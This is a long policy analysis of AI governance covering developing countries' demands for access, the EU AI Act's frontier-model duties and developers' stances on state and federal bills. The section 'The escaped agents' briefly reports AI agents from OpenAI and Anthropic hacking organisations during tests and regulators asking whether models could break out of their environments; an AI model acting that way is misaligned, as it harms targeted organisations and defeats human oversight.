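China presents its "equal right to develop" AI as a right for poorer countries too, and many of them agree. Most countries have no developer near the frontier. In the UN resolutions, regional strategies and summit declarations they have backed since 2024, their governments ask for computing power, data, training, money and a say in the rules. None of these texts contains a pause or a limit on model capability.

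### Two UN resolutions

On 21 March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, 78/265, without a vote. The United States led the drafting, and more than 120 other countries backed it, according to UN DESA's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*. The draft, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (UN General Assembly, 2024), listed Brazil, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates among its first sponsors, but not India, China or Saudi Arabia. China had joined as a co-sponsor by the time the resolution passed. On 1 July the Assembly adopted resolution 78/311, which China had proposed with over 140 co-sponsors, according to China Daily's *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution on global AI cooperation* (2024). The United States was one of the co-sponsors.

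The March resolution encourages testing before deployment. It also calls on governments to stop using AI systems that can't comply with human rights law or that pose "undue risks" to those rights. That call is the closest either resolution comes to a red line, meaning a use or ability that nobody should allow. But it concerns how people use AI, not how capable a model may become, and each government decides which systems are unacceptable.

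The July resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), contains no such request. It emphasises "equal opportunities" to develop and use AI, encourages more funding and training for developing countries, and calls for a "non-discriminatory business environment". That last phrase fits China's complaints about American chip controls, though the resolution doesn't mention them.

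Both resolutions begin by resolving to close the AI divide between countries, leave out military AI, and favour technology transfer only "on mutually agreed terms", so the technology's owner can refuse. Neither resolution is binding, so a government's support for them is weak evidence of whether it would accept a binding limit.

### From risk to access

The subject of the international AI summit declarations changed between 2023 and 2026. The table compares the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the Paris statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), and the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026). The last row counts "risk", "risks" and "risk-based".

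| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in 2024 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 89 countries and two international organisations |
| China, India, Brazil, Kenya, UAE | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| United States, United Kingdom | Yes | No | Yes |
| Saudi Arabia | Yes | No | Yes |
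| Nigeria | Yes | Yes | No |
| South Africa | No | Yes | No |
| Main concern | Misuse and loss of control of the most capable models | Open and inclusive AI; narrower digital divides | Affordable access, adoption and skills |
| Mentions of risk | 18 | 1 | 0 |

India's summit was the fourth in the series and the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Governments at Bletchley had warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but the New Delhi declaration never uses the words "risk" or "safety" and uses "voluntary" ten times. It had 91 signatories after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined (IANS, 2026, *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*). The United States and Britain, which had refused to sign in Paris, accepted the New Delhi text, which placed no requirements on them.

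India, Brazil and Kenya had all signed the Bletchley warning about dangerous AI. The shift away from that subject was already well under way at the Paris summit, which France hosted. Hosts have a lot of influence over the wording, and India wanted to talk about access when it hosted. The shift is therefore not evidence that developing countries had stopped worrying about dangerous AI.

### Why they distrust the leaders' rules

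Developing countries made their case most fully in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts delegations from 163 countries. Uruguay spoke for China and the Group of 77 (2026), the main coalition of developing countries at the UN. It called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and said that governance couldn't succeed if only the countries with the greatest technological capabilities shaped it. The South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, warned in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) of lasting dependence on foreign AI systems, including some trained on those countries' own data.

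A year earlier, the leaders of BRICS, a group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, had expressed this worry about artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most kinds of work. They wrote that it could create "new forms of technological dependence" if a few actors controlled it. They asked for access to AI technology and its "critical components", which presumably include chips, and opposed technical standards that keep developing economies out of the market. China signed too, so the statement doesn't represent only countries that are far behind.

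The argument is roughly that if the leading countries stop everyone at today's level, they keep the best models, the chips and the data centres, while everyone else remains a customer who has to accept the seller's prices and conditions. The seller's government can also end the service, as Anthropic's foreign customers found in June 2026, or ration the chips, as the diffusion rule would have done to India.

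Some of these governments have faced similar limits before. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five countries keep their nuclear weapons and barred all other members from having them. In the early 1970s João Augusto de Araújo Castro, Brazil's ambassador to Washington, accused the great powers of trying to freeze the distribution of world power, which is almost exactly what the freeze prediction describes. Brazil stayed out of the treaty until 1998. India never joined, and after it tested a nuclear device in 1974, the main suppliers formed a group to control nuclear exports. In the 1980s the United States refused to sell India one of its most powerful supercomputers, fearing it would help a weapons programme, and offered a weaker one for weather forecasting. India then built its own, completing it in 1991.

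The history supports the complaint about dependence, but it doesn't show that the leaders' rules were bad for everyone else. A country without nuclear weapons is probably safer because its neighbours don't have them either. Comparing AI to nuclear weapons also understates what countries give up by limiting AI, since AI, unlike nuclear weapons, can be used to diagnose diseases and teach children.

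The argument for access is strongest against chip controls and limits on open-weight models, which take away things that poorer countries could use now. It is weaker against a pause at the frontier, because without one the leaders would move further ahead and their customers would depend on them even more. The Group of 77's objection to being left out of the decision would still apply to a pause, but a fairer negotiation could resolve it.

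### Different countries, different aims

African governments want to build AI as well as buy it. The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) says AI development should rely mainly on African investment, "to ensure sovereign AI capabilities". In Kigali in April 2025, 52 African governments promised shared computing centres and a $60 billion fund, according to AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The fund would cover four years of the rent Anthropic pays for Musk's Colossus 1 cluster.

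The African Union strategy also treats safety as a serious issue. It proposes an annual conference on AI safety and security and calls for the African Union Commission to lead Africa's part in debates about "existential risks". Most of its safety section concerns more immediate dangers, such as disinformation, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons. It criticizes the fact that international discussions of AI mostly take place in rich countries, which many Africans can't afford to travel to.

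Kenya has worked more closely than most developing countries with the countries leading AI development. It sponsored the American resolution from the first draft, and in November 2024 it was the only African founding member of an international network of AI safety institutes.

Brazil wants both access and binding rules. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva said at the BRICS summit that AI must not be "a privilege for the few" (D’Auria, in *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*). In December 2024 the Brazilian Senate passed a bill that would ban some uses of AI, including social scoring by the state, and impose duties on high-risk systems. Fines could reach 50 million reais or 2 percent of a company's revenue. The bill then went to the Chamber of Deputies. Its bans concern uses rather than capability, so Brazil's support for it isn't evidence either way on whether Brazil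 would accept a pause.

India briefly tried something close to licensing. On 1 March 2024 its information technology ministry told large platforms to get explicit permission before offering untested or unreliable AI models to Indian users. Start-ups and investors protested, and the ministry dropped the requirement two weeks later. Its guidelines of November 2025 rely mostly on existing law. By then India hoped to become a major AI power itself. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes the New Delhi summit as a display of India's ambition to counterbalance the United States and China. According to Nolan's headline, the event brought a $200 billion boost.

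The Gulf states have money and energy but lack chips. The UAE and Saudi Arabia are building some of the world's largest data centres with American hardware, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with Washington. The UAE also has its own model developers and co-chaired an AI governance meeting in Geneva in 2025 (Al Mesmar and Bouverot (2025), in *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement*).

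These governments also disagree about red lines. In November 2023 a General Assembly committee voted on the first UN resolution on autonomous weapons, which mainly requested a report. Brazil voted for it, India voted against it, and Saudi Arabia and the UAE abstained.

Campaigners from developing countries have asked for more than their governments have. In April 2026, Global Partners Digital (2026) and five Latin American and African organisations urged the Global Dialogue to define red lines for unacceptable uses. After the meeting, CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* asked for several bans, including on mass biometric surveillance and on AI that makes biological or nuclear threats worse. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas where the co-chairs saw agreement emerging (AI's promise for development,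 the divides between countries, human rights and child protection, and international cooperation), and red lines are not among them.

### What a pause would cost a bystander

According to the freeze prediction, laggards refuse a universal pause because it ends their chance of catching up. Kenya has no real chance of building the first superintelligence, so it has nothing of this kind to lose. We can see what this implies by adding a third country, one that can't win, to Roussel and colleagues' model. If the race ends safely, the bystander gets the loser's share, 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, the bystander suffers the cost C like everyone else. With the same 15 percent risk, its expected payoff is

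1 − W if both leaders pause,

0.85 × (1 − W) − 0.15 × C if both leaders race.

The bystander gets more from a pause than from a race whenever the loser's share or the cost of a catastrophe is above zero. With W = 0.7 and C = 1, it gets 0.30 from a pause and 0.105 from a race. It bears the risk of the race but cannot win, so it should want the leaders to stop.

That assumes a pause leaves W unchanged. The access argument is, in effect, that a pause would raise W because leaders who write the rules would keep more of the benefits. If W rose from 0.7 to 0.9, the bystander would get only 0.10 from the pause, slightly less than from the race. At C = 2, it would prefer the pause even if the leaders kept everything, since its payoff from the race would be −0.045. A government's stance therefore depends on how much it fears a catastrophe and how far it trusts the leaders to share.

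A pause in frontier AI development would delay better models, which might matter most where doctors and teachers are scarce. The African Union's strategy cites a 2023 estimate that generative AI could add $2.2 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year to the world economy. If Africa captured 5 percent of that, it would gain $110 billion to $220 billion a year. A pause would still leave the models of 2023, and much better ones, in use. It also wouldn't worsen the obstacles the strategy describes, which are mostly shortages of electricity, internet connections, data and skills.

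The main reason the freeze prediction gives for refusal doesn't apply to countries this far behind. The prediction is also untested, because all of these declarations predate Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026, and a government that asks for more computing power hasn't rejected a limit on the most powerful models. India and the UAE are harder cases than Kenya, because they hope to have leading developers one day and might think a pause would prevent that.

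### Could sharing buy their consent?

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests that access could persuade countries to accept limits on AI. Members that agreed not to have nuclear weapons got a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five nuclear powers would work towards disarmament. Nearly every country eventually joined, though many complain that the five have not kept their side of the bargain. Under a separate deal in 2008, the supplier countries lifted their ban on civilian nuclear trade with India. In return, India opened its civilian reactors to inspection and repeated its promise not to test nuclear weapons, but it kept the weapons it had.

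A similar exchange has already happened in AI, although its purpose was to keep technology from China rather than to make AI safe. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024. In November 2025 the US government allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips each, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. Both companies accepted enforceable limits on how they used the technology in order to get it.

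The Gulf states had something to offer in return. Most members of the Group of 77 have much less bargaining power, because they couldn't credibly threaten to build a frontier model of their own. The same weakness limits the bargain of sharing in return for restraint when the trailing side is too far behind. But a treaty would still need these countries, if only to stop developers from moving their data centres to a country that hadn't signed.

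The leaders could also share access without giving away the most dangerous technology. Two networks of civil society groups from developing countries have proposed a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory. It would be a public computing facility that researchers from poorer countries could use (CADE). An international body that ran such a facility could supervise its use and reserve time on it for countries that accepted a limit. This would offer those countries more than the UN resolutions do, and they could lose their access if they broke the agreement. The Group of 77 asked in Geneva for financing, technology transfer and fair access to digital infrastructure, but it didn't offer to accept limits in return. The leading countries haven't proposed such an exchange either.

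## The European Union: a trailing power with binding rules

Unlike most of the Group of 77, the European Union has a market that the leading developers don't want to lose, with about 450 million mostly well-off people. In 2024 it adopted the AI Act, the first broad binding law on AI. China's earlier binding rules each covered a particular kind of AI, such as recommendation algorithms, deepfakes or generative services. The EU is also far behind in developing AI. In mid-2025 its best developer, the French company Mistral, was 13 points behind the leader on Epoch AI's index, more than twice China's gap.

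The EU's adoption of the AI Act does not contradict the freeze prediction, which is that laggards refuse limits that hold every developer at its current level. The Act stops nobody from training a better model. Its strictest duties apply to the models trained with the most computation, which in practice are mostly American. These duties are closer to a limit on the leaders, which laggards should welcome according to the catch-up prediction, but France and Germany tried to remove them.

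### The line at 10^25

The European Commission, the EU's executive, treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10^23 FLOP to train. According to the announcement *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the developer of any such model must adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data, and document the model for the authorities and for companies that build on it. Open-weight developers can skip most of the documentation unless their model falls into the class with stricter rules.

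That class consists of models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's online text of the Act, a model is presumed to belong to this class if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold if it is as capable as those above it, and can change the threshold as the technology changes.

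*Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) reports that 10^25 was a compromise between negotiators who wanted 10^24 and others who wanted 10^26. The table applies all three thresholds to Epoch AI's estimates.

| Model | Estimated training FLOP | Above 10^24 | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.9 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No |
| Alibaba, Qwen3-235B | 4.8 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No |
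| OpenAI, GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mistral Large 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 3.5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If these estimates are about right, the EU's threshold covers a European model but misses two Chinese models that scored about as well as Grok 3, unless the Commission adds them. The Commission says the threshold is under review.

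*Article 55*, as reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's website, requires developers above the line to test their models, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and reduce systemic risks from the "development, the placing on the market, or the use" of a model. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act therefore combines disclosure with mandatory testing, but developers don't need permission to release a model.

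### Fines and recalls

According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), these duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and models already on the market by then generally have until August 2027 to comply. For the first year, the Commission's AI Office could only talk to developers informally. Since 2 August 2026, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, it "can compel" them.

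The Commission can now demand documents and access to a model in order to evaluate it. Under *Article 93* of the same European Commission text, it can ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer offers its own remedy for a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise binding. "Ask" sounds mild, but refusal is one of the grounds for a fine in the European Commission's *Article 101*. The maximum is

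3 percent of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Three percent of turnover equals €15 million when turnover is €500 million. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could pay up to €1.5 billion, whereas one with €50 million could pay up to €15 million, or 30 percent of its turnover. Fines must be proportionate and the EU's top court can reduce them, so a small developer would be unlikely to pay the maximum, but it still has more reason than a large one to worry about the €15 million.

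### How the duties nearly disappeared

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT came out. The chatbot's success surprised European lawmakers, and they began adding rules for general-purpose models, then usually called foundation models. In November 2023, weeks before the negotiations ended, France, Germany and Italy circulated *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), a joint paper proposing "mandatory self-regulation" for these models through codes of conduct.

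Under the plan from France, Germany and Italy, developers would have published data sheets describing their models' intended uses and the results of bias studies, according to Agence Europe. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reported that the plan would have imposed no penalties at first. According to Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*, the three governments argued that the risks came from applications of AI rather than from the technology. IBM had said much the same in Washington. But a hospital or bank using someone else's model would have had legal duties concerning faults that only the model's developer could find or correct. On 28 November a group of AI experts warned the German government that leaving foundation models out would make the Act a historic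 failure.

France and Germany each had a company that hoped to compete with OpenAI. France's was Mistral, which was seven months old. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, advised Mistral and owned shares in it, and he warned that the Act could kill the company. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that strict safety rules for applications would be enough, because application makers would choose trustworthy models and model developers would have to compete on safety. Aleph Alpha, in Heidelberg, had just announced more than $500 million in funding from backers including Bosch and SAP, and it lobbied the German government for a similar exemption.

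Spain, which chaired the talks among member states, had no comparable company. The privacy professionals' association IAPP (2023) reported that Spain's AI minister, Carme Artigas, was open to changing the rules but wanted to keep the transparency duties. If a bystander is added to Roussel and colleagues' model, it predicts roughly this split between countries with and without a contender. Italy doesn't fit, since it had no developer of similar promise but still joined France and Germany, and three or four governments are too few to prove the pattern.

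It isn't obvious that the rules would have hurt Mistral at the time. Its only public model had 7.3 billion parameters. By the usual rule of thumb, it would have reached 10^25 FLOP only after training on

10^25 / (6 × 7.3 × 10^9) ≈ 2.3 × 10^14 tokens,

or 230 trillion, more than six times what Alibaba later used for Qwen3. But negotiators hadn't settled on the threshold yet, and Mistral planned to grow. Mistral Large 2, which probably crossed the line, came out the following July. Mistral was resisting a burden on the company it hoped to become, which a comparison of current ranks would miss.

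The negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023 that kept the binding duties. President Emmanuel Macron complained two days later that Europe, already far behind the Americans and Chinese, would be regulating things it no longer produced or invented. France withheld its support until February 2024. Parliament endorsed the text on 13 March and the member states on 21 May, according to European Sources Online.

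Later in February, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million in Mistral. Some members of the European Parliament complained that the talk of a European champion had been a front for American lobbying. The investment was small compared with the €385 million Mistral had raised in December, and Mistral had its own reasons to oppose the rules. But the deal weakened the claim that exempting Mistral would make Europe independent of American companies.

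### What Europe delayed and what it kept

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, warned in a report that Europe was losing competitiveness. EU leaders called for a "simplification revolution" that November. In July 2025 Mensch and dozens of other executives, including the head of Airbus, asked the Commission to delay the Act's main remaining duties by two years, both for general-purpose models and for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and medical devices. The Commission refused, and the duties for general-purpose models began on schedule in August.

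Three months later it proposed delaying the high-risk rules after all. The Council of the EU announced the final approval on 29 June 2026 (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Rules for stand-alone systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, moved from August 2026 to December 2027. Rules for AI inside regulated products, such as lifts and toys, moved by a year to August 2028. Machinery makers no longer have to follow the AI Act directly, though machinery law will impose similar requirements.

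The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) did not change the 10^25 presumption, and it expanded the AI Office's authority, which now generally covers applications that a developer's sister companies build on its models. It also banned AI systems for making sexual images of real people without their consent. The retreat therefore helped European manufacturers, banks and hospitals much more than it helped American AI laboratories.

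This looks like favouritism, but the official explanation is also plausible. Technical standards for the high-risk rules were late, so a lift maker, for example, couldn't easily show that it complied. Many countries also hadn't set up authorities to enforce the rules. Model developers already had a code of practice to follow, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral had signed.

EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November 2026. According to Xinhua, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said Europe planned seven large computing centres for about €30 billion and needed at least €500 billion for its wider goal of technological sovereignty. Plans on this scale suggest that European leaders think they can catch up while keeping their rules for frontier models.

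### The escaped agents

Two of the Commission's first serious cases were the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and Claude's attacks on three organisations during tests, which Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was talking to both companies on 31 July, two days before its powers began.

OpenAI and Anthropic both handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). It asked the most advanced developers about outside evaluation, how they monitored the use of their models, and their security, including whether the models ran in environments they couldn't break out of. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations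 of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission would confirm only that it was assessing their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act exempts models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before release. Lawyers told Euronews that this put the tests out of the Commission's reach. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, and the reference to "development" in Article 55 supports their view. Much may depend on whether the agents used a model that the company was already selling in Europe, because the developer would already have had duties to reduce that model's risks. The lawyers have a much stronger case if the model was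 unreleased.

If the lawyers are right, a company could train a dangerous model and use it internally for months without breaking the Act. Amodei's proposed federal law would cover that period.

### Why Europe acted first

The Act's duties for frontier models bind mostly foreign firms, so they burden Europe less than they would the United States. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) acknowledged that only "a handful of companies" made models with systemic risk. Fortune (2026) describes the new enforcement team as part of a "tech sovereignty" strategy that combines regulation with investment in European AI. The EU also delayed the high-risk rules but not these duties, which fits this explanation.

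Yet the governments with the most to gain from slowing American developers were the ones that tried to drop the duties. The Act also does little to hold those developers back or help Mistral catch up, because OpenAI can train its next model in Texas and sell it outside the EU while it deals with European regulators. The original 2021 proposal focused on uses of AI, so many of the firms it would have bound were European.

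Europe's tradition of product safety law explains that proposal better. The EU has long required makers of machines and toys to show that their products are safe before selling them, and the Commission applied the same method to AI. Parliament then added protections for fundamental rights. But Mensch and the three governments appealed to the same tradition when they argued for regulating applications instead of models. The tradition therefore explains why Europe has an AI law at all much better than it explains the 10^25 threshold, which probably had more to do with ChatGPT and with Parliament's insistence on binding duties.

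The EU trails in AI but could regulate the leaders because its market is large. Companies often follow EU rules everywhere because running one version of a product is cheaper, and other governments copy the rules. This pattern is known as the "Brussels Effect". Chun and colleagues expect the AI Act to spread in both ways. Their example of copying is poor because the Philippine privacy law they cite dates from 2012, four years before the EU law it supposedly followed, though it did draw on an older EU directive.

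The EU can use access to its market to get documents, tests and perhaps a recall, but it probably couldn't impose a pause without the United States or China. A developer that makes €2 billion a year in the EU, for example, would pay €100 million for tests rather than leave. If the EU demanded a worldwide halt to training that would cost the company €5 billion, leaving would be cheaper.

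## Do positions on actual laws follow rank?

When the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, developers had to decide whether to sign the accompanying code of practice. Decisions like this are better evidence than speeches. Between 2024 and 2026, developers took public positions on seven specific texts: four state bills, a proposed federal ban on state AI laws, the European code, and a federal bill that Anthropic drafted. If rank explains who accepts restraint, leading and trailing developers should mostly be on opposite sides.

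The comparison starts with the eight developers in the mid-2025 ranking. A developer counts as leading if its best model was within about 3 points of the top score on Epoch AI's index at the time, which is roughly the index's margin of error. Otherwise it counts as trailing. Silence on a text counts as neither support nor opposition. Alibaba and DeepSeek took no clear position on any of the seven texts, which leaves six developers.

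### The same promise with and without a penalty

In May 2024, 16 companies became the first to sign the Seoul commitments. They promised to publish safety plans and not to release models whose risks were too high, but nobody could fine them for breaking the promise. The signers were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the UAE's Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. The list includes the world's leading developers and companies that had never been near the frontier, so rank had little to do with signing.

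California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed that August, would have made something similar enforceable. It applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire auditors, be able to shut a model down, and not release one that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) described the bill's targets as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist", and noted that developers already claimed to follow similar procedures. In the June version, fines could reach 10 percent of a model's development cost, excluding labour, and 30 percent for a repeated violation.

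All six developers had signed in Seoul. Three months later, three opposed the bill, two favoured it and Mistral took no clear position.

OpenAI (2024) headed its letter of 21 August on SB 1047 "OPPOSE", although one published table lists the company as a supporter. OpenAI argued that Washington should regulate frontier models because weapons risks are a matter of national security and a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. It did not argue that the duties were too expensive. The federal bills OpenAI said it had endorsed would have supported a government safety institute, research and education, which is much less than imposing a duty on developers. Anthropic agreed that the federal government was in theory the better regulator but doubted that Congress would act in time. More than two years later, Congress still had not passed a law regulating frontier models.

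Google warned that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024). Meta objected to "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" in a June letter quoted in Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), which were not competing for the lead, shared the concern about open source but supported the bill's goals. CalMatters (2024) still listed Google and Meta as opponents in August. Musk supported the bill, probably more out of fear of AI than because of xAI's rank.

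In a July letter, Anthropic (2024) refused to support the bill unless the legislature removed a proposed new agency and most of the state's power to punish companies before any harm had occurred. It wanted developers to choose the content of their own safety plans, and to share liability if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe. The legislature made about half the changes Anthropic had asked for, which weakened the bill. In a second letter, on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told the governor that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs" but that it was "not certain of this".

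In July, Anthropic was hardly more willing than Google to accept the bill as it stood. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reports that a legislative analysis listed Google as opposed unless amended, while Anthropic had headed its own letter "support if amended". Unlike Google, Anthropic changed its mind after the amendments.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected to deciding which models to regulate by their cost and computation, because smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous and the bill might give the public a false sense of security (Newsom, 2024).

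### Lighter laws after the veto

A year later to the day, Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the 10^26 threshold but required much less. Developers above the threshold with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework whose contents they choose, report on each new frontier model, and send California summaries of the risks from internal use. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the legislature responded to objections by dropping independent audits and cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

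The law resembles what Anthropic had asked for in July 2024, including its 15-day deadline for reporting most serious incidents, but it omits the liability clause. Anthropic supported it in September 2025, when its Claude Opus 4 was about 7 points behind GPT-5. Several trade associations opposed it. OpenAI asked the state to treat developers as complying if they followed the European code or a federal agreement, which is neither support nor opposition.

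New York's RAISE Act also covers the largest frontier developers and requires published safety plans, but it gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a milder version, close to SB 53, and signed it that December. OpenAI and Anthropic then expressed support for it. Amodei lists it among the laws Anthropic helped pass, although his co-founder Jack Clark had said in June that the company had no official position and that the bill looked too broad.

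It seems fairest to treat Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as joint leaders by December. Google was ahead, with Gemini 3 Pro at 154 in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, but the interval for that score runs from 151.5 to 158.4, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both just released new models.

Illinois's SB 315, another disclosure law for frontier developers, followed in early 2026. Anthropic, by then ranked at or near the top, supported it. No other developer's position is clear enough to include.

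### Signing in Europe and lobbying in Washington

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The ban would have bound the states rather than the developers, so a company that supported it was opposing limits on itself. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass it. Amodei called it "far too blunt an instrument" in the New York Times. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. OpenAI had asked the White House for relief from state laws in March, before the ban was proposed, so it isn't counted here as supporting or opposing the ban.

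The European code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models that pose systemic risk. By 1 August 2025, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Mistral, Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and Cohere had signed all three chapters. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, objecting that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act.

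At the time, OpenAI, xAI and Google were within about 2 points of each other, Anthropic was about 5 points behind the leader, and Mistral and Meta were at least 12 behind. The two furthest behind took opposite positions, though Meta still had to comply with the Act itself.

### Anthropic's own bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. The bill was meant to put into law the company's June proposal for mandatory outside testing. The government could block a model only by proving in court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, The Next Web reported, and evaluators would not need a licence. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) gives the test's other threshold as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. SB 53 uses nearly the same figures to define the risks that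 developers must write about, while Anthropic's draft would have made them the minimum for blocking a model. The draft would also have left the Commerce Department as effectively the only agency able to block one, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*.

Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill then before Congress. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that it didn't contain everything the company wanted, partly because the ideas in Amodei's September essay were too new to put into legal language. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reasonably answers that a company that circulates a bill is asking for what the bill contains. Although Anthropic was asking Congress for less than it was asking for in public, the draft still counts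 as support for binding restraint, because it would have given the government a power over Anthropic that no statute then provided.

David Sacks, by now a former White House adviser, attacked the draft from the other side. The draft defined frontier models as those trained with more than 10^25 operations, and Sacks predicts in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. At the chip prices assumed earlier, a training run of that size costs about $14 million now and would cost $3.5 million in four years, which many start-ups could afford. His prediction is plausible unless the final bill also exempts companies with low revenue, as SB 53 does.

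No other developer's position on Anthropic's draft or on the main bill is clear enough to count. Anthropic preferred its own weaker text, but that alone doesn't show that it opposed the stronger one.

### The count

In the table, "for" means supporting the restraint, so a company that supported the ban on state laws is listed as "against". The last column shows whether the positions fit the simplest claim about rank, that leaders favour rules and laggards oppose them.

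| Measure | Developer | Rank at the time | Stance on restraint | Leaders for, laggards against? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, August 2024 | Anthropic | In front | For, with doubts | Hit |
| | OpenAI | In front | Against | Miss |
| | Google | In front | Against | Miss |
| | Meta | In front | Against | Miss |
| | xAI | Behind | For | Miss |
| Ban on state laws, May–June 2025 | Google | In front | Against | Miss |
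| | Meta | Behind | Against | Hit |
| | Anthropic | Behind | For | Miss |
| EU code, July–August 2025 | OpenAI | In front | For | Hit |
| | Google | In front | For | Hit |
| | xAI | In front | For, safety chapter only | Hit |
| | Anthropic | Behind | For | Miss |
| | Mistral | Behind | For | Miss |
| | Meta | Behind | Against | Hit |
| SB 53, September 2025 | Anthropic | Behind | For | Miss |
| RAISE Act, December 2025 | OpenAI | In front | For | Hit |
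| | Anthropic | In front | For | Hit |
| SB 315, early 2026 | Anthropic | In front | For | Hit |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Anthropic | In front | For | Hit |

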